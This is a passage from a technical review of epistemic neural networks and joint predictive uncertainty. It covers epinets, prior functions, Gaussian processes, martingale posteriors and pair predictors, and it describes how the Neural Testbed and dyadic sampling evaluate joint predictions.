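The two sources of variation are easy to separate in the simplest example. Let there be one unknown weight with prior variance 1, noise with variance 1, and $N$ observations, all at $x = 1$. The exact posterior variance is $1/(N+1)$. The matrix $P_0$ is now a single random vector $p$, and the trained epinet's variance is

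$$\frac{\lVert c_1 + \dots + c_N + p \rVert^2}{(N+1)^2}$$

The prior function alone contributes $1/(N+1)^2$. The perturbed labels alone contribute $N/(N+1)^2$ on average, and the two add up to the right answer:

| Observations $N$ | Exact variance | Prior function alone | Perturbed labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

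Perturbed labels supply nearly all of the correct uncertainty at inputs with plenty of data. They contribute nothing in a direction that the data do not cover at all, where the prior function supplies the full variance of 1. A method that uses only one of the two therefore gets the uncertainty wrong at some inputs.

The match is exact only on average, because $p$ and the vectors $c_i$ are not quite perpendicular when the index is short. With one observation, the variance is $0.5 + 0.5\,c_1^\top p$. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.18 for an index of dimension 8 and 0.09 for dimension 30, against a correct value of 0.5. More data do not shrink the error relative to the correct variance. As $N$ grows, its standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{2/D_Z}$ of that variance, or 50 per cent at dimension 8 and 26 per cent at dimension 30. Only a longer index reduces the error. Drawing more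 values of $z$ does not help, because the program draws the vectors only once.

### How far the theorem reaches

Osband and colleagues describe the theorem as a sanity check. Unlike the theorem, their experiments use nonlinear networks and index dimensions of 8 and 30, and the main experiments do not perturb the labels. In the one-dimensional case with nine observations, leaving out the perturbation would make the variance ten times too small.

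A stronger penalty on the weights can make up for some of this, because it stops the learnable part from fully cancelling the prior function. In the example, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 4.16 brings the variance at $N = 9$ back to 0.1 without perturbed labels. But the same penalty gives a variance of 0.0016 at $N = 99$, where the exact variance is 0.01. If the penalty also applies to the base weight, the estimate after nine observations falls from 0.9 to 0.68 times the average label. Weight decay can therefore replace label noise only if developers retune it for each dataset size.

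In their ablations, Osband and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Neural Testbed | ImageNet with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer index | Better joint and marginal predictions | Better joint predictions, marginal not always |
| Extra hidden layers in the learnable network | Little effect | Worse |
| Prior scale | Joint predictions suffer if it is too small or too large | Rapidly worse if it is too large |
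| Weight decay | Worse if very small or very large | Little effect overall; a large value helps joint predictions and slightly harms marginal ones |

The benefit of a longer index and the improvement in joint predictions from heavy weight decay on ImageNet are both consistent with the linear analysis. On the Testbed, widening the learnable network made no difference once it was large enough. On ImageNet, dividing all the scores by a number below 1 after training also improved the results, especially the joint log loss. This makes each sampled function more confident and increases the differences between functions, so training had not produced the best amount of variation.

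### Who chooses the prior scale

In the theorem, the prior scale equals the true standard deviation $s_0$, which is unknown in practice. On the Testbed, Osband and colleagues roughly adjusted the prior scale and weight decay to the amount of training data and the noise in each problem. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which tests an epinet on an image transformer, sets the scale to 1. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) treats the scale as the setting that controls prior belief about the uncertainty, which is accurate but doesn't help in choosing a value.

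Testing on data does little to reveal a badly chosen prior scale. Suppose a developer in the one-dimensional example sets the prior scale to 3 instead of 1 and adjusts the penalty to match. After nine observations, the variance is 0.11 when it should be 0.10, but in a direction without data, it is 9 when it should be 1. The mistake would barely affect results on familiar inputs, while an agent that explores where its uncertainty is greatest would immediately act on the inflated variance.

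Osband and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, because the prior function lets a designer encode beliefs about the problem. They also say the prior function's design, initialization and scaling are essential for good performance. An epinet's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore partly reflects its designer's assumptions.

### Priors that vary too little

The shape of the prior function matters as well as its scale. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) plots the usual random networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, and shows that they are close to straight lines over the range of the data. If a prior function is a straight line, a straight-line correction that cancels it at two clusters of data also cancels it everywhere between them. The network then becomes confident in the gap, where it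 has no data. This happened in the paper's regression test with random-network priors and with ordinary ensembles.

Their replacement is a sum of $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets:

$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(\omega_{z,j}^\top x + b_{z,j}\bigr)$$

The frequencies come from a distribution with a length scale $\ell$. The function's values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of about $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, which is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three. By choosing $\ell$, the designer directly sets the distance over which an observation should reduce uncertainty.

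Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the priors on eight public regression datasets. They sorted each one by one of its inputs and held out the middle third as unfamiliar data. One score is the chance that a badly predicted unfamiliar point gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. The other is the correlation between a point's uncertainty and its error:

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
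|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without priors | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Usual random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were much better at detecting gaps in the data, but the plain ensemble was best at ranking its own errors. Neither score measures joint predictions. The test also gave each of ten priors its own correcting network, so it provides little evidence about how well a single epinet would learn to cancel such wavy functions.

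The length scale replaces the prior scale as the number to tune. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each reinforcement learning environment from four candidates after a preliminary run, and their choices ranged from 1 to 7.5. They attribute the difference to a trade-off. A prior that varies quickly maintains uncertainty in unvisited states, but in an environment with many dimensions it is harder for the network to cancel in visited states.

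### Learning the prior from simulated data

The paper on molecular designs trains the epinet's prior network on simulations before training the epinet on any real labels. For each $z$, the prior network learns to approximate a different random function drawn from a Gaussian process. The prior network's weights then stay fixed, as in the usual design.

In a test with functions of 1, 2, 8 and 64 inputs, the different epinets had similar marginal losses. Only epinets whose priors suited the functions had good joint losses, and the pretrained one did best. This is direct evidence that the quality of joint predictions depends on the prior function, which has little effect on marginal scores. But the simulated functions used for pretraining came from the same family as the test functions, so the pretrained prior was bound to suit them.

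A search for drug molecules was a harder test, although its pool of candidates also included simulated ones labelled by a Gaussian process. After 50 rounds of 25 molecules, the ten best molecules averaged 0.913 of the maximum possible strength with the pretrained prior, 0.904 with a cosine prior, 0.897 with a linear prior and 0.830 with random selection. The pretrained version also dropped the base network's mean prediction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

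### Inputs that the features confuse

A frozen base network keeps only the distinctions that helped with its original task. Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs gives a husky and a wolf identical features. An epinet that receives only those features and $z$ then gives the same output for both animals at every $z$. Once training on huskies labeled as dogs has reduced its uncertainty about huskies, its uncertainty about wolves is equally low. Changing the training loss cannot restore the difference between the animals, because the epinet's input doesn't contain it.

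On the Testbed, the features include the raw input, which removes the problem. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues add to the prior function small random networks that take the whole photograph as input. The prior can then distinguish the husky from the wolf, but the learnable network still cannot. If the prior adds $z$ to one animal's score and $-z$ to the other's, no single correction cancels both. The image networks therefore replace false confidence with some uncertainty that remains even after training on many labels for each animal. Real features rarely coincide exactly, so both errors are usually milder than in this example.

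### Later changes to the design

Some recent work extends the epinet. For regression, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds a separate output for the variance of the noise, so that the epinet represents epistemic uncertainty and the added output represents aleatoric uncertainty. Classifiers trained with log loss can represent aleatoric uncertainty without a separate output. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet to sample the values of all of an agent's actions jointly, so that each sample preserves the relations between actions.

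Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, changed the epinet's prior function for GFlowNets, which are models that build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Their enhanced version replaces the sum of random networks weighted by $z$ with the output of one random network picked by chance. It found all the high-reward regions of small grids with fewer samples than the standard epinet. On their largest grid the two were practically equal, with errors of 9.13 and 9.14, compared with 9.74 without an epinet.

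Their pseudocode chooses a new random network at every step, independently of $z$. The learnable network has no information about which random network is in use, so it can cancel only the average of the random networks. The differences between them therefore act as noise that does not fade as data accumulate. This noise may well help a model keep exploring, but it no longer measures epistemic uncertainty. Redrawing at every step also removes the single shared index that joint predictions depend on.

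## Joint predictions without an epistemic index

An ENN makes joint predictions by giving every input in a batch the same random index. Other models make them without an index. Gaussian processes compute the covariance between outputs from a formula, sequence models predict labels one after another, and pair predictors learn from questions that two people have answered.

### Covariance from a formula

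A Gaussian process treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ before any data arrive. After $n$ labels with noise variance $s^2$ at the inputs $X$, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr) = k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,k(X,x')$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training inputs. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 examples.

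The Laplace approximation adapts the idea to trained networks. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. As *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes, the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, so developers often apply the method to the last layer alone and fix all the others. For one output, the last layer multiplies the features $\phi(x)$ by a weight vector, which gives

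$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x'), \qquad \Sigma = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the log loss on the data for the last-layer weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior on them. In regression, $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance from the epinet's linear theorem, with features in place of inputs. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) points out that the Laplace approximation is exact in this case because the output is linear in these weights.

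Suppose inputs A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and $\lambda$ and the noise variance are both 1. Before any data, the outputs at A and B are independent with variance 1. The output at C is the sum of these two outputs, so observing one label for C reduces both variances to 2/3 and creates a covariance of −1/3. If the output at A then turns out to be 1 higher than predicted, the prediction for B falls by 0.5.

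Classification is harder because the average softmax of normally distributed scores has no exact formula. A program can sample the scores for a whole batch together, multiply the label probabilities across inputs, and average the products over samples, as with an ENN. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) avoids sampling by fitting a separate distribution to each input's label probabilities, which omits the covariance between inputs.

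Developers can add a last-layer Laplace approximation to a trained network without changing its predictions. *Approximate Bayesian Neural Operators* (2022) describes the computational overhead as very small, but this holds only when the network has few outputs. The covariance matrix of the last-layer weights, $\Sigma$, has 16.8 million entries for 4,096 features and one output, but about 4.2 trillion for 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the larger case needs further approximation.

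The main weakness is that the features come from a single trained network. If they are identical for a husky and a wolf, the outputs for the two animals have a correlation of 1. *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (2024) instead learns the features and the distribution over the last layer together. A second problem is that the regression formula for uncertainty contains the training inputs but not their labels. Once the features, noise and prior are set, labels that contradict the model do not increase its uncertainty, so a Gaussian process can be confident in wrong predictions.

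Combining several networks helps with the first problem. The covariance of the mixture is the average of the networks' covariances plus the covariance of their mean predictions, so disagreement between networks that learned different features counts as uncertainty.

### Labels generated one at a time

Any model that predicts the next label from earlier ones also defines a joint prediction, by the chain rule. To sample from it, a program draws one label, adds it to the model's context as if it were observed data, and draws the next.

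Suppose a coin has shown three heads and one tail, and a model gives heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 4/6. Generating more tosses from the model, and updating the counts after each one, is like drawing from an urn with four red balls and two black ones and returning each ball with another of the same colour. The share of red settles towards a limit that differs from run to run. Over many runs, the limits average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and their distribution is the exact Bayesian posterior for the coin's probability of heads under a uniform prior. After 30 heads and 10 tails, the standard deviation would be 0.07.

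Cai and colleagues warn against two shortcuts. The first is to draw every toss from the first prediction of 4/6, which makes the share of heads come out near 0.67 in every run. A bandit learner that relies on such averages always picks the action that currently looks best. The second is to always take the most likely label, which produces only heads.

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) made this procedure a general method of inference. The analyst chooses a rule for predicting the next observation, uses it to add a long run of generated observations to the data, and calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data. Repeating this gives a distribution for that quantity, the martingale posterior. If the rule is a Bayesian posterior predictive, the result is the ordinary posterior.

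The rule must satisfy a martingale condition, which requires the prediction after one more generated observation to equal the current prediction on average. In the urn, a draw changes the prediction from 4/6 to either 5/7 or 4/7, and the average is (4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6. If the condition failed, generated data, which contain no new information, would shift the model's predictions in a direction known in advance.

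*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes the method as prior-free, meaning that the analyst states no prior on the parameters. The prediction rule still involves assumptions. For example, the Bayesian bootstrap, a special case of the method, generates only values that are already in the data, so after one coin toss that lands heads, it assigns probability 1 to every later toss being heads.

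Recent work takes the rule from a pretrained network. TabPFN is a transformer trained on synthetic tables. It predicts the label of a new row from the other rows in its context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) notes that such networks give no uncertainty for a predicted mean. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) build a martingale posterior on TabPFN. They report coverage close to the stated level, which for a 95 per cent range means containing the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Its coverage is often better than that of standard Bayesian baselines.

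For bandits, Cai and colleagues train a model on click records from earlier news articles, then use it to generate 500 outcomes for each new article. On 2,280 articles outside the training data, their ranges for the click rate reached the stated coverage, while those from an ensemble of 50 networks did very poorly. They suggest that the ensemble measures uncertainty about the average click rate for a given headline, whereas the learner needs the rate for the particular article. If articles with similar headlines average 5 per cent but range from 2 to 8, every network can correctly predict 5, and the ensemble then doesn't capture the variation between articles. An epinet that receives only the headline would have the same problem.

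Thompson sampling with a Gaussian linear model on the last layer of a trained network also did badly in these experiments, with high regret. However, the best sequence model did only modestly better than a simple Bayesian learner that ignored the headlines.

The method needs computation at every decision, as well as records from many earlier tasks. Comparing ten articles requires generating 5,000 outcomes. Each outcome takes little computation in this case because a fixed summary of past clicks replaces the full history.

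### When the order of the labels matters

A sequence model can make sensible predictions at each step and still give an inconsistent joint prediction. Suppose a model predicts tosses of a coin of unknown bias. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, then predicts that each toss will repeat the previous one with probability 0.9. It therefore gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. These probabilities must be equal for such a coin, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail.

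The model's epistemic uncertainty then depends on how one measures it. The excess probability of two heads is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, which suggests great uncertainty about the coin. But the share of heads in a long generated run is always close to 0.5, as if there were no such uncertainty. The model also violates the martingale condition, since after one head it gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss but 0.82 on the one after.

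Transformers can develop this fault because they usually encode the position of each item. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* compares three remedies: training on reordered data, penalizing order dependence, and changing the attention mask, which determines what other items can influence each item. Changing the mask worked best.

Such masks make the next prediction independent of the order of the items before it, but Mittal and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that work, later proved that they do not guarantee the stronger property of exchangeability. In their counterexample, the first two labels are independent and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The third is 0 with a probability equal to the share of 1s among the first two. The prediction for the third label ignores the order of the first two, yet the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 4/9 and its reordering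 1, 0, 1 has probability 1/9.

In tests on synthetic data, the special mask had no advantage over the standard one, which lets each item depend only on earlier items. Beyond the sequence lengths used in training, the standard mask was about 10 per cent better. It also lets the program reuse stored calculations, so generating $T$ labels takes on the order of $T^2$ operations instead of $T^3$.

Large language models can also learn from examples in a prompt (in-context learning). Many researchers have proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale condition in three experiments and found violations. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more examples in the way Bayesian learning requires. These results are for 2024 models, and newer models would have to be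 tested separately.

Cai and colleagues argue that a learned model need not be exchangeable to be useful. Their regret bound requires exchangeability only of the real outcomes. An imperfect model adds at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\,\Delta}$$

to the regret per round, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\Delta$ is the model's excess log loss over a whole sequence of outcomes for one action. False order dependence raises $\Delta$, so the bound already accounts for it.

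The condition is still strict. With ten actions, keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires an excess loss of at most 0.002 nats per sequence. As with the one-shot guarantee, a measured loss alone does not determine $\Delta$. More rounds do not remove the penalty, because if the model wrongly rules out a good action, the learner may never try it and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

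### Pairs of answers to one question

The pair predictor of Johnson and colleagues avoids both priors and long sequences. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the true share of people who give answer $y$ to question $x$. A model that cannot tell some questions apart makes the same prediction for the whole group. If its pair predictions are calibrated, they equal the group's average:

$$\hat P(y_1,y_2) = E\bigl[\,p(y_1\mid x)\,p(y_2\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

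The product appears because the two people answer independently. Subtracting $\hat P(y_1)\hat P(y_2)$ leaves the covariance of the true probabilities within the group, and setting $y_1=y_2$ gives the epistemic variance defined earlier. The algebra is the same as for the coin of unknown bias, but the average is over real questions instead of environments that are possible under a prior.

For example, suppose half of the coins in a collection land heads 40 per cent of the time and half 60 per cent, and the model cannot distinguish them. For a coin from this collection, it predicts heads with probability 0.5 and two heads in two flips with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. The variance of the heads probability across coins is therefore 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.1, which is the distance between each coin's true heads probability and 0.5.

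Johnson and colleagues also show that calibration alone guarantees that the true probability lies within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the prediction for at least 95 per cent of the inputs, where $V$ is the variance. For these coins that distance is 0.45, so the guarantee is valid but very loose.

The two answers must be independent. If the second person sees the first answer, the resulting agreement will look like epistemic uncertainty. Small variances also take many pairs to estimate. Estimating the 0.01 above with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 15,600 pairs from coins that the model cannot distinguish.

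Johnson and colleagues tested the method on photographs that each had labels from more than 50 people, so they could estimate the true label probabilities. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. They compared each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error:

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of variance | Same, harder version |
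|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Pair predictor | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Pair predictor on the Gaussian-process network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The epinet predicted only about a fifth of its actual error on the original images, while the pair predictors came much closer. This difference partly reflects tuning. Johnson and colleagues chose all settings by likelihood on single labels or pairs, and single-label likelihood is a weak guide to the right prior scale for an epinet. The actual error also includes patterns that a network fails to fit. All the functions in an epinet can miss the same pattern, so their disagreement does not reveal this kind of error.

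The method also works for long answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of π. For a digit the model had not learned, a statement that the digit was seven became about ten times as probable when the same statement was already in the context. A statement about a known digit may also have a low probability, because a true answer can be phrased in many ways, but including it once in the context should not make it much more probable.

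Imperfect calibration can produce impossible results, such as the negative variances that some of the image models gave until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against them. More fundamentally, the pair predictor covers only two labels of one input, so it gives no covariance between different inputs, and its variance does not determine the probabilities of three or more labels.

### How they compare with an ENN

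| Method | Training data | Cost of one joint sample | Use in Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENN with an epinet | One label per input | A small epinet pass per input, after one shared base pass | Direct, with one index for all actions |
| Gaussian process | One label per input | Order $m^3$ for $m$ inputs, after the $n^3$ step | Direct, on small datasets |
| Last-layer Laplace | One label per input | One draw of last-layer weights, after one base pass per input | Direct, but limited by fixed features |
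| Sequence model | Many earlier tasks with many labels each | One model call per generated label | Direct, if the generated run is long enough |
| Pair predictor | Two independent labels per input | None across different inputs | Unsuitable alone |

A model that samples its last-layer weights also fits the definition of an ENN, with the random numbers used to draw the weights as its index. The covariance formula removes the need for an index only when the decision method can use the covariance directly. A pair predictor could supply a mean and variance for each action, but sampling each action's value separately would repeat the mistake described earlier in the example of 1,000 actions that share one value.

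The methods also differ in how they learn from a new label. With fixed features, last-layer regression has an exact update that takes on the order of $P^2$ operations for $P$ features. A sequence model adds the label to its context and needs no further training, whereas an ENN usually needs more gradient steps.

Cai and colleagues see a further advantage for sequence models at the start of a task, when an ensemble has no data to resample and its prior functions are random. Their model learns from past tasks how much actions with similar descriptions tend to differ. The pretrained epinet for molecular designs reduces this advantage by learning its prior from simulated functions. If no earlier tasks or suitable simulations exist, the designer still has to choose a prior by hand.

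## How joint predictions are tested

Researchers can calculate a joint log loss for any of these methods, but the result depends heavily on which inputs they batch together. The main benchmarks come from the DeepMind team that designed the epinet. The first used artificial problems, where the team knew the true label probabilities, and later ones used photographs.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built *The Neural Testbed*, an open-source benchmark, to score marginal and joint predictions on the same problems. In each problem, the environment is a random neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two classes. The test has four steps:

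1. Draw a random network and use it to label a training set, with inputs from a standard normal distribution.
2. Train the method on these examples.
3. Draw a batch of $\tau$ new inputs, and draw a label for each from the random network's probabilities.
4. Divide the probability $p$ that the random network gave to the whole batch of labels by the probability $\hat p$ that the trained method gave to it, and take the logarithm.

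The KL loss is the average of $\ln(p/\hat p)$ over many batches of labels, where $p$ is the probability of a batch under the environment and $\hat p$ is its probability under the method. A batch with $p = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.1$ contributes ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

The training sets come in seven sizes, between 1 and 1,000 examples. Osband and colleagues also vary the noise by dividing the random network's scores by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. When the scores for the two classes differ by 0.1, the likelier class has a probability of 0.99995 at the lowest temperature, 0.73 at the middle one and 0.55 at the highest. They use ten random networks for each combination of size and temperature, which makes 210 problems.

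Even exact Bayesian inference scores above zero on this scale. Suppose a coin always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. If that side is heads, ten heads in a row have a true probability of 1, but an exact Bayesian predictor gives them 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats. The lowest achievable loss on the Testbed is unknown because nobody can do exact inference for these networks. But it is the same for every method, so differences between scores are still meaningful.

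| Method | Loss at order 1 | Ten times that loss | Loss at order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.367 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.375 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.30 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.015 |
| SGMCMC | 0.122 | 1.22 | 0.947 |

If a method multiplies its marginal predictions, its loss at order 10 should be ten times its marginal loss, because the test inputs are drawn independently. For the plain network, that would be 1.29, but the reported loss is 1.367. The gap of 0.08 presumably comes from estimation error, so the small differences among the first four methods mean little. Osband and colleagues likewise conclude that ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop do no better than a plain network at order 10.

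The hypermodel's joint loss is 0.19 nats below ten times its marginal loss, and the gap is about 0.27 nats for both the ensemble with prior functions and SGMCMC. Each gap compares a method's joint loss with its own marginal loss, so it measures how much the predicted dependence between labels lowered the joint loss. SGMCMC should approach exact inference given enough computation, so its first place is some evidence that the score measures what it is meant to measure.

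Prior functions helped most when training examples were scarce. With only two input dimensions, 100 examples are already plenty. Adding members to a plain ensemble did not provide the same benefit, since the gains beyond ten members were within the margin of error. A Gaussian process on the last-layer features of a trained network did worse than all seven methods in the table, so Osband and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

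Osband and colleagues drew the prior functions for the ensemble with prior functions from the same distribution as the environments, so the ensemble effectively started with the correct prior. Developers rarely have this advantage with real data. Osband and colleagues also chose every method's settings to minimize the marginal loss plus a tenth of the joint loss on the Testbed itself.

To check how much the results depend on the generator, the tuned methods were tested on data generated by networks with seven different activation functions and with hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint losses remained highly correlated across generators, while their marginal losses were sometimes negatively correlated. But all of the generators were random two-layer networks, so the check shows little about other kinds of data.

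### Why random batches miss dependence

The Testbed's random batches can test joint predictions in two dimensions because ten random points on a plane often lie close together. In higher dimensions, random inputs are usually so far apart that their labels are almost independent, even under an exact Bayesian predictor. A method can then multiply its marginal predictions with almost no loss in score.

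*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* uses the bag of coins described earlier, in which each coin has its own unknown bias, to demonstrate the problem. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and a batch consists of ten tosses of randomly chosen coins, some coin appears at least twice in only about 4 per cent of batches. A predictor that never learns and always answers 0.5 has an expected loss of 6.93 nats, and exact Bayesian inference improves on this by only 0.0025 nats. For a bag of $M$ coins and batches of $\tau$ tosses, Osband and colleagues prove that this gap is at most on the order of $\tau^3/M$.

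The same effect appears in logistic regression, where the label's probability depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. With five input dimensions, a predictor that always answers 0.5 had less than twice the loss of the exact predictor, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random inputs is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, so the label for one gives very little information about the label for the other. Researchers cannot keep enlarging the batches, because the computation needed to evaluate a joint prediction accurately grows quickly with the number of inputs it covers.

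### Dyadic sampling

Osband and colleagues proposed dyadic sampling instead. The tester draws two inputs at random, then fills each place in the batch with one or the other, chosen with equal probability. Most batches of ten therefore contain several copies of both inputs.

The coins show why the test uses two inputs. The table gives the expected log loss of three predictors on ten tosses:

| Predictor | Random coins from 1,000 | Ten tosses of one coin | Five tosses each of two coins |
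|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |
| Always 0.5, independently | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Treats all coins as one coin | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |

Random batches distinguish the exact predictor from the one that links unrelated coins, but not from the one that never learns. Batches that repeat a single coin distinguish it from the one that never learns, but not from the one that links unrelated coins. Only the batch with two coins distinguishes it from both.

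The effect can be larger with photographs. Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 0.7 for each of two photographs, and is tested on five copies of each. Multiplying the marginals gives a joint log loss of $-10\ln 0.7$, or 3.57 nats. Now suppose the network's uncertainty is wholly epistemic and independent between the two photographs. Each sampled function then gives every copy of a photograph the same label with certainty. The probability that all ten labels are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the loss is 0.71 nats. The marginal predictions, and therefore the marginal losses, are the same in both cases.

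In a 100-dimensional version of the Testbed, joint loss on random batches of ten ranked the methods the same way as marginal loss. On dyadic batches, joint loss differed greatly between methods and ranked them in roughly the same order as random batches had in two dimensions. Dyadic sampling also showed that prior functions still helped in high dimensions, which was not apparent under random sampling. As the dimension grew, this benefit extended to larger training sets.

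Osband and colleagues then used ten public datasets. The smallest had 120 training examples of flower measurements, and the largest had 240,000 images of handwritten digits. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and training set size. The methods' marginal losses did not differ significantly, but their dyadic losses differed widely. Across methods, the correlation between dyadic loss on the Testbed and on the real datasets was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The results were similar when they counted only the full training sets.

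In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues added the epinet to the comparison, using Testbed problems with 2, 10 and 100 dimensions. The epinet had a lower joint loss than a plain ensemble of 100 networks, with less than twice the parameters of a single network. They report that it also balanced joint loss and computation better than ensembles with prior functions did.

### Links between different inputs

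Dyadic batches mostly test whether a method handles repeats of the same input correctly and avoids linking unrelated inputs. They rarely test links between different but related inputs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so only about one in a thousand random pairs of photographs shares a class. A network could score well even if learning the label for a husky didn't change its prediction for a wolf, as it should. Such links matter in decisions like choosing two films for an unknown user.

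Osband and colleagues acknowledge that some predictors could do well on dyadic batches and badly on very large random ones. For example, three drawings might each show a rabbit or a duck, with the number of ducks always even and the four possible combinations equally likely. The labels of any two drawings are independent, but together they determine the third. A predictor that treats all three labels as independent gets the best possible dyadic score, but its joint loss for one label per drawing is ln 8 instead of ln 4. This cannot happen with Gaussian processes, because means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution. Osband and colleagues expect pairs to be enough in most practical problems, but they do not prove it for neural networks.

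### The ImageNet comparison

The largest test in *Epistemic Neural Networks* uses ImageNet. Osband and colleagues trained 100 separate ResNet-50 networks and combined them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They also trained single ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers and added an epinet to each. To compute the joint score, they divided the evaluation images into pairs and drew a batch of ten from each pair.

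Adding an epinet barely changed classification error or marginal log loss. For both scores, enlarging a single ResNet worked better than enlarging the ensemble. On joint log loss, the ensemble improved with size more than the single ResNets did, but the epinet did much better than either. It beat the 100-member ensemble with fewer total parameters than two ensemble members combined. Even a few sampled functions were enough to improve on the plain ResNet.

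The paper charts these losses but doesn't list the values. Its abstract claims an advantage over ensembles of "hundreds or more particles", but the largest ensemble in the experiment had 100.

Osband and colleagues also compared the epinet with four single-model methods from a public collection of baselines. They tuned each method to minimize joint loss, on condition that its marginal loss did not become worse than the published value. The epinet beat all four:

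| Baseline | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| MIMO, several subnetworks inside one network | Better marginal scores than a ResNet, but no further gain in joint predictions |
| Dropout | Noticeably better joint loss than a ResNet, but worse than an ensemble with a similar amount of computation |
| SNGP, a Gaussian process layer on a modified network | Joint loss worse than an ensemble of 10, and lower accuracy |
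| Heteroscedastic model, which learns how noisy each label is | Joint loss close to that of the ensemble of 100 |

The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, when the epinet was compared with ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18 networks. Osband and colleagues did not tune a temperature after training in these tests, so the epinet's advantage does not depend on that adjustment.

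The ImageNet and CIFAR ensembles had no prior functions. On the Testbed, ensembles without prior functions did no better than a single network at order 10, and adding prior functions greatly improved them. The image experiments therefore show that an epinet beats the usual kind of ensemble, but not how it compares with an ensemble that has suitable priors. They also do not show how much of the gain comes from the epinet's design and how much from its prior.

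### Repeated images and copied labels

A predictor could exploit the repetition in dyadic batches. If a plain network is given the rule that identical images always have the same label, its joint prediction is the product of one marginal probability for each distinct image. In the batch with five copies of each of two photographs, this rule reduces the loss from 3.57 to 0.71 nats, although the network has learned nothing about its own uncertainty.

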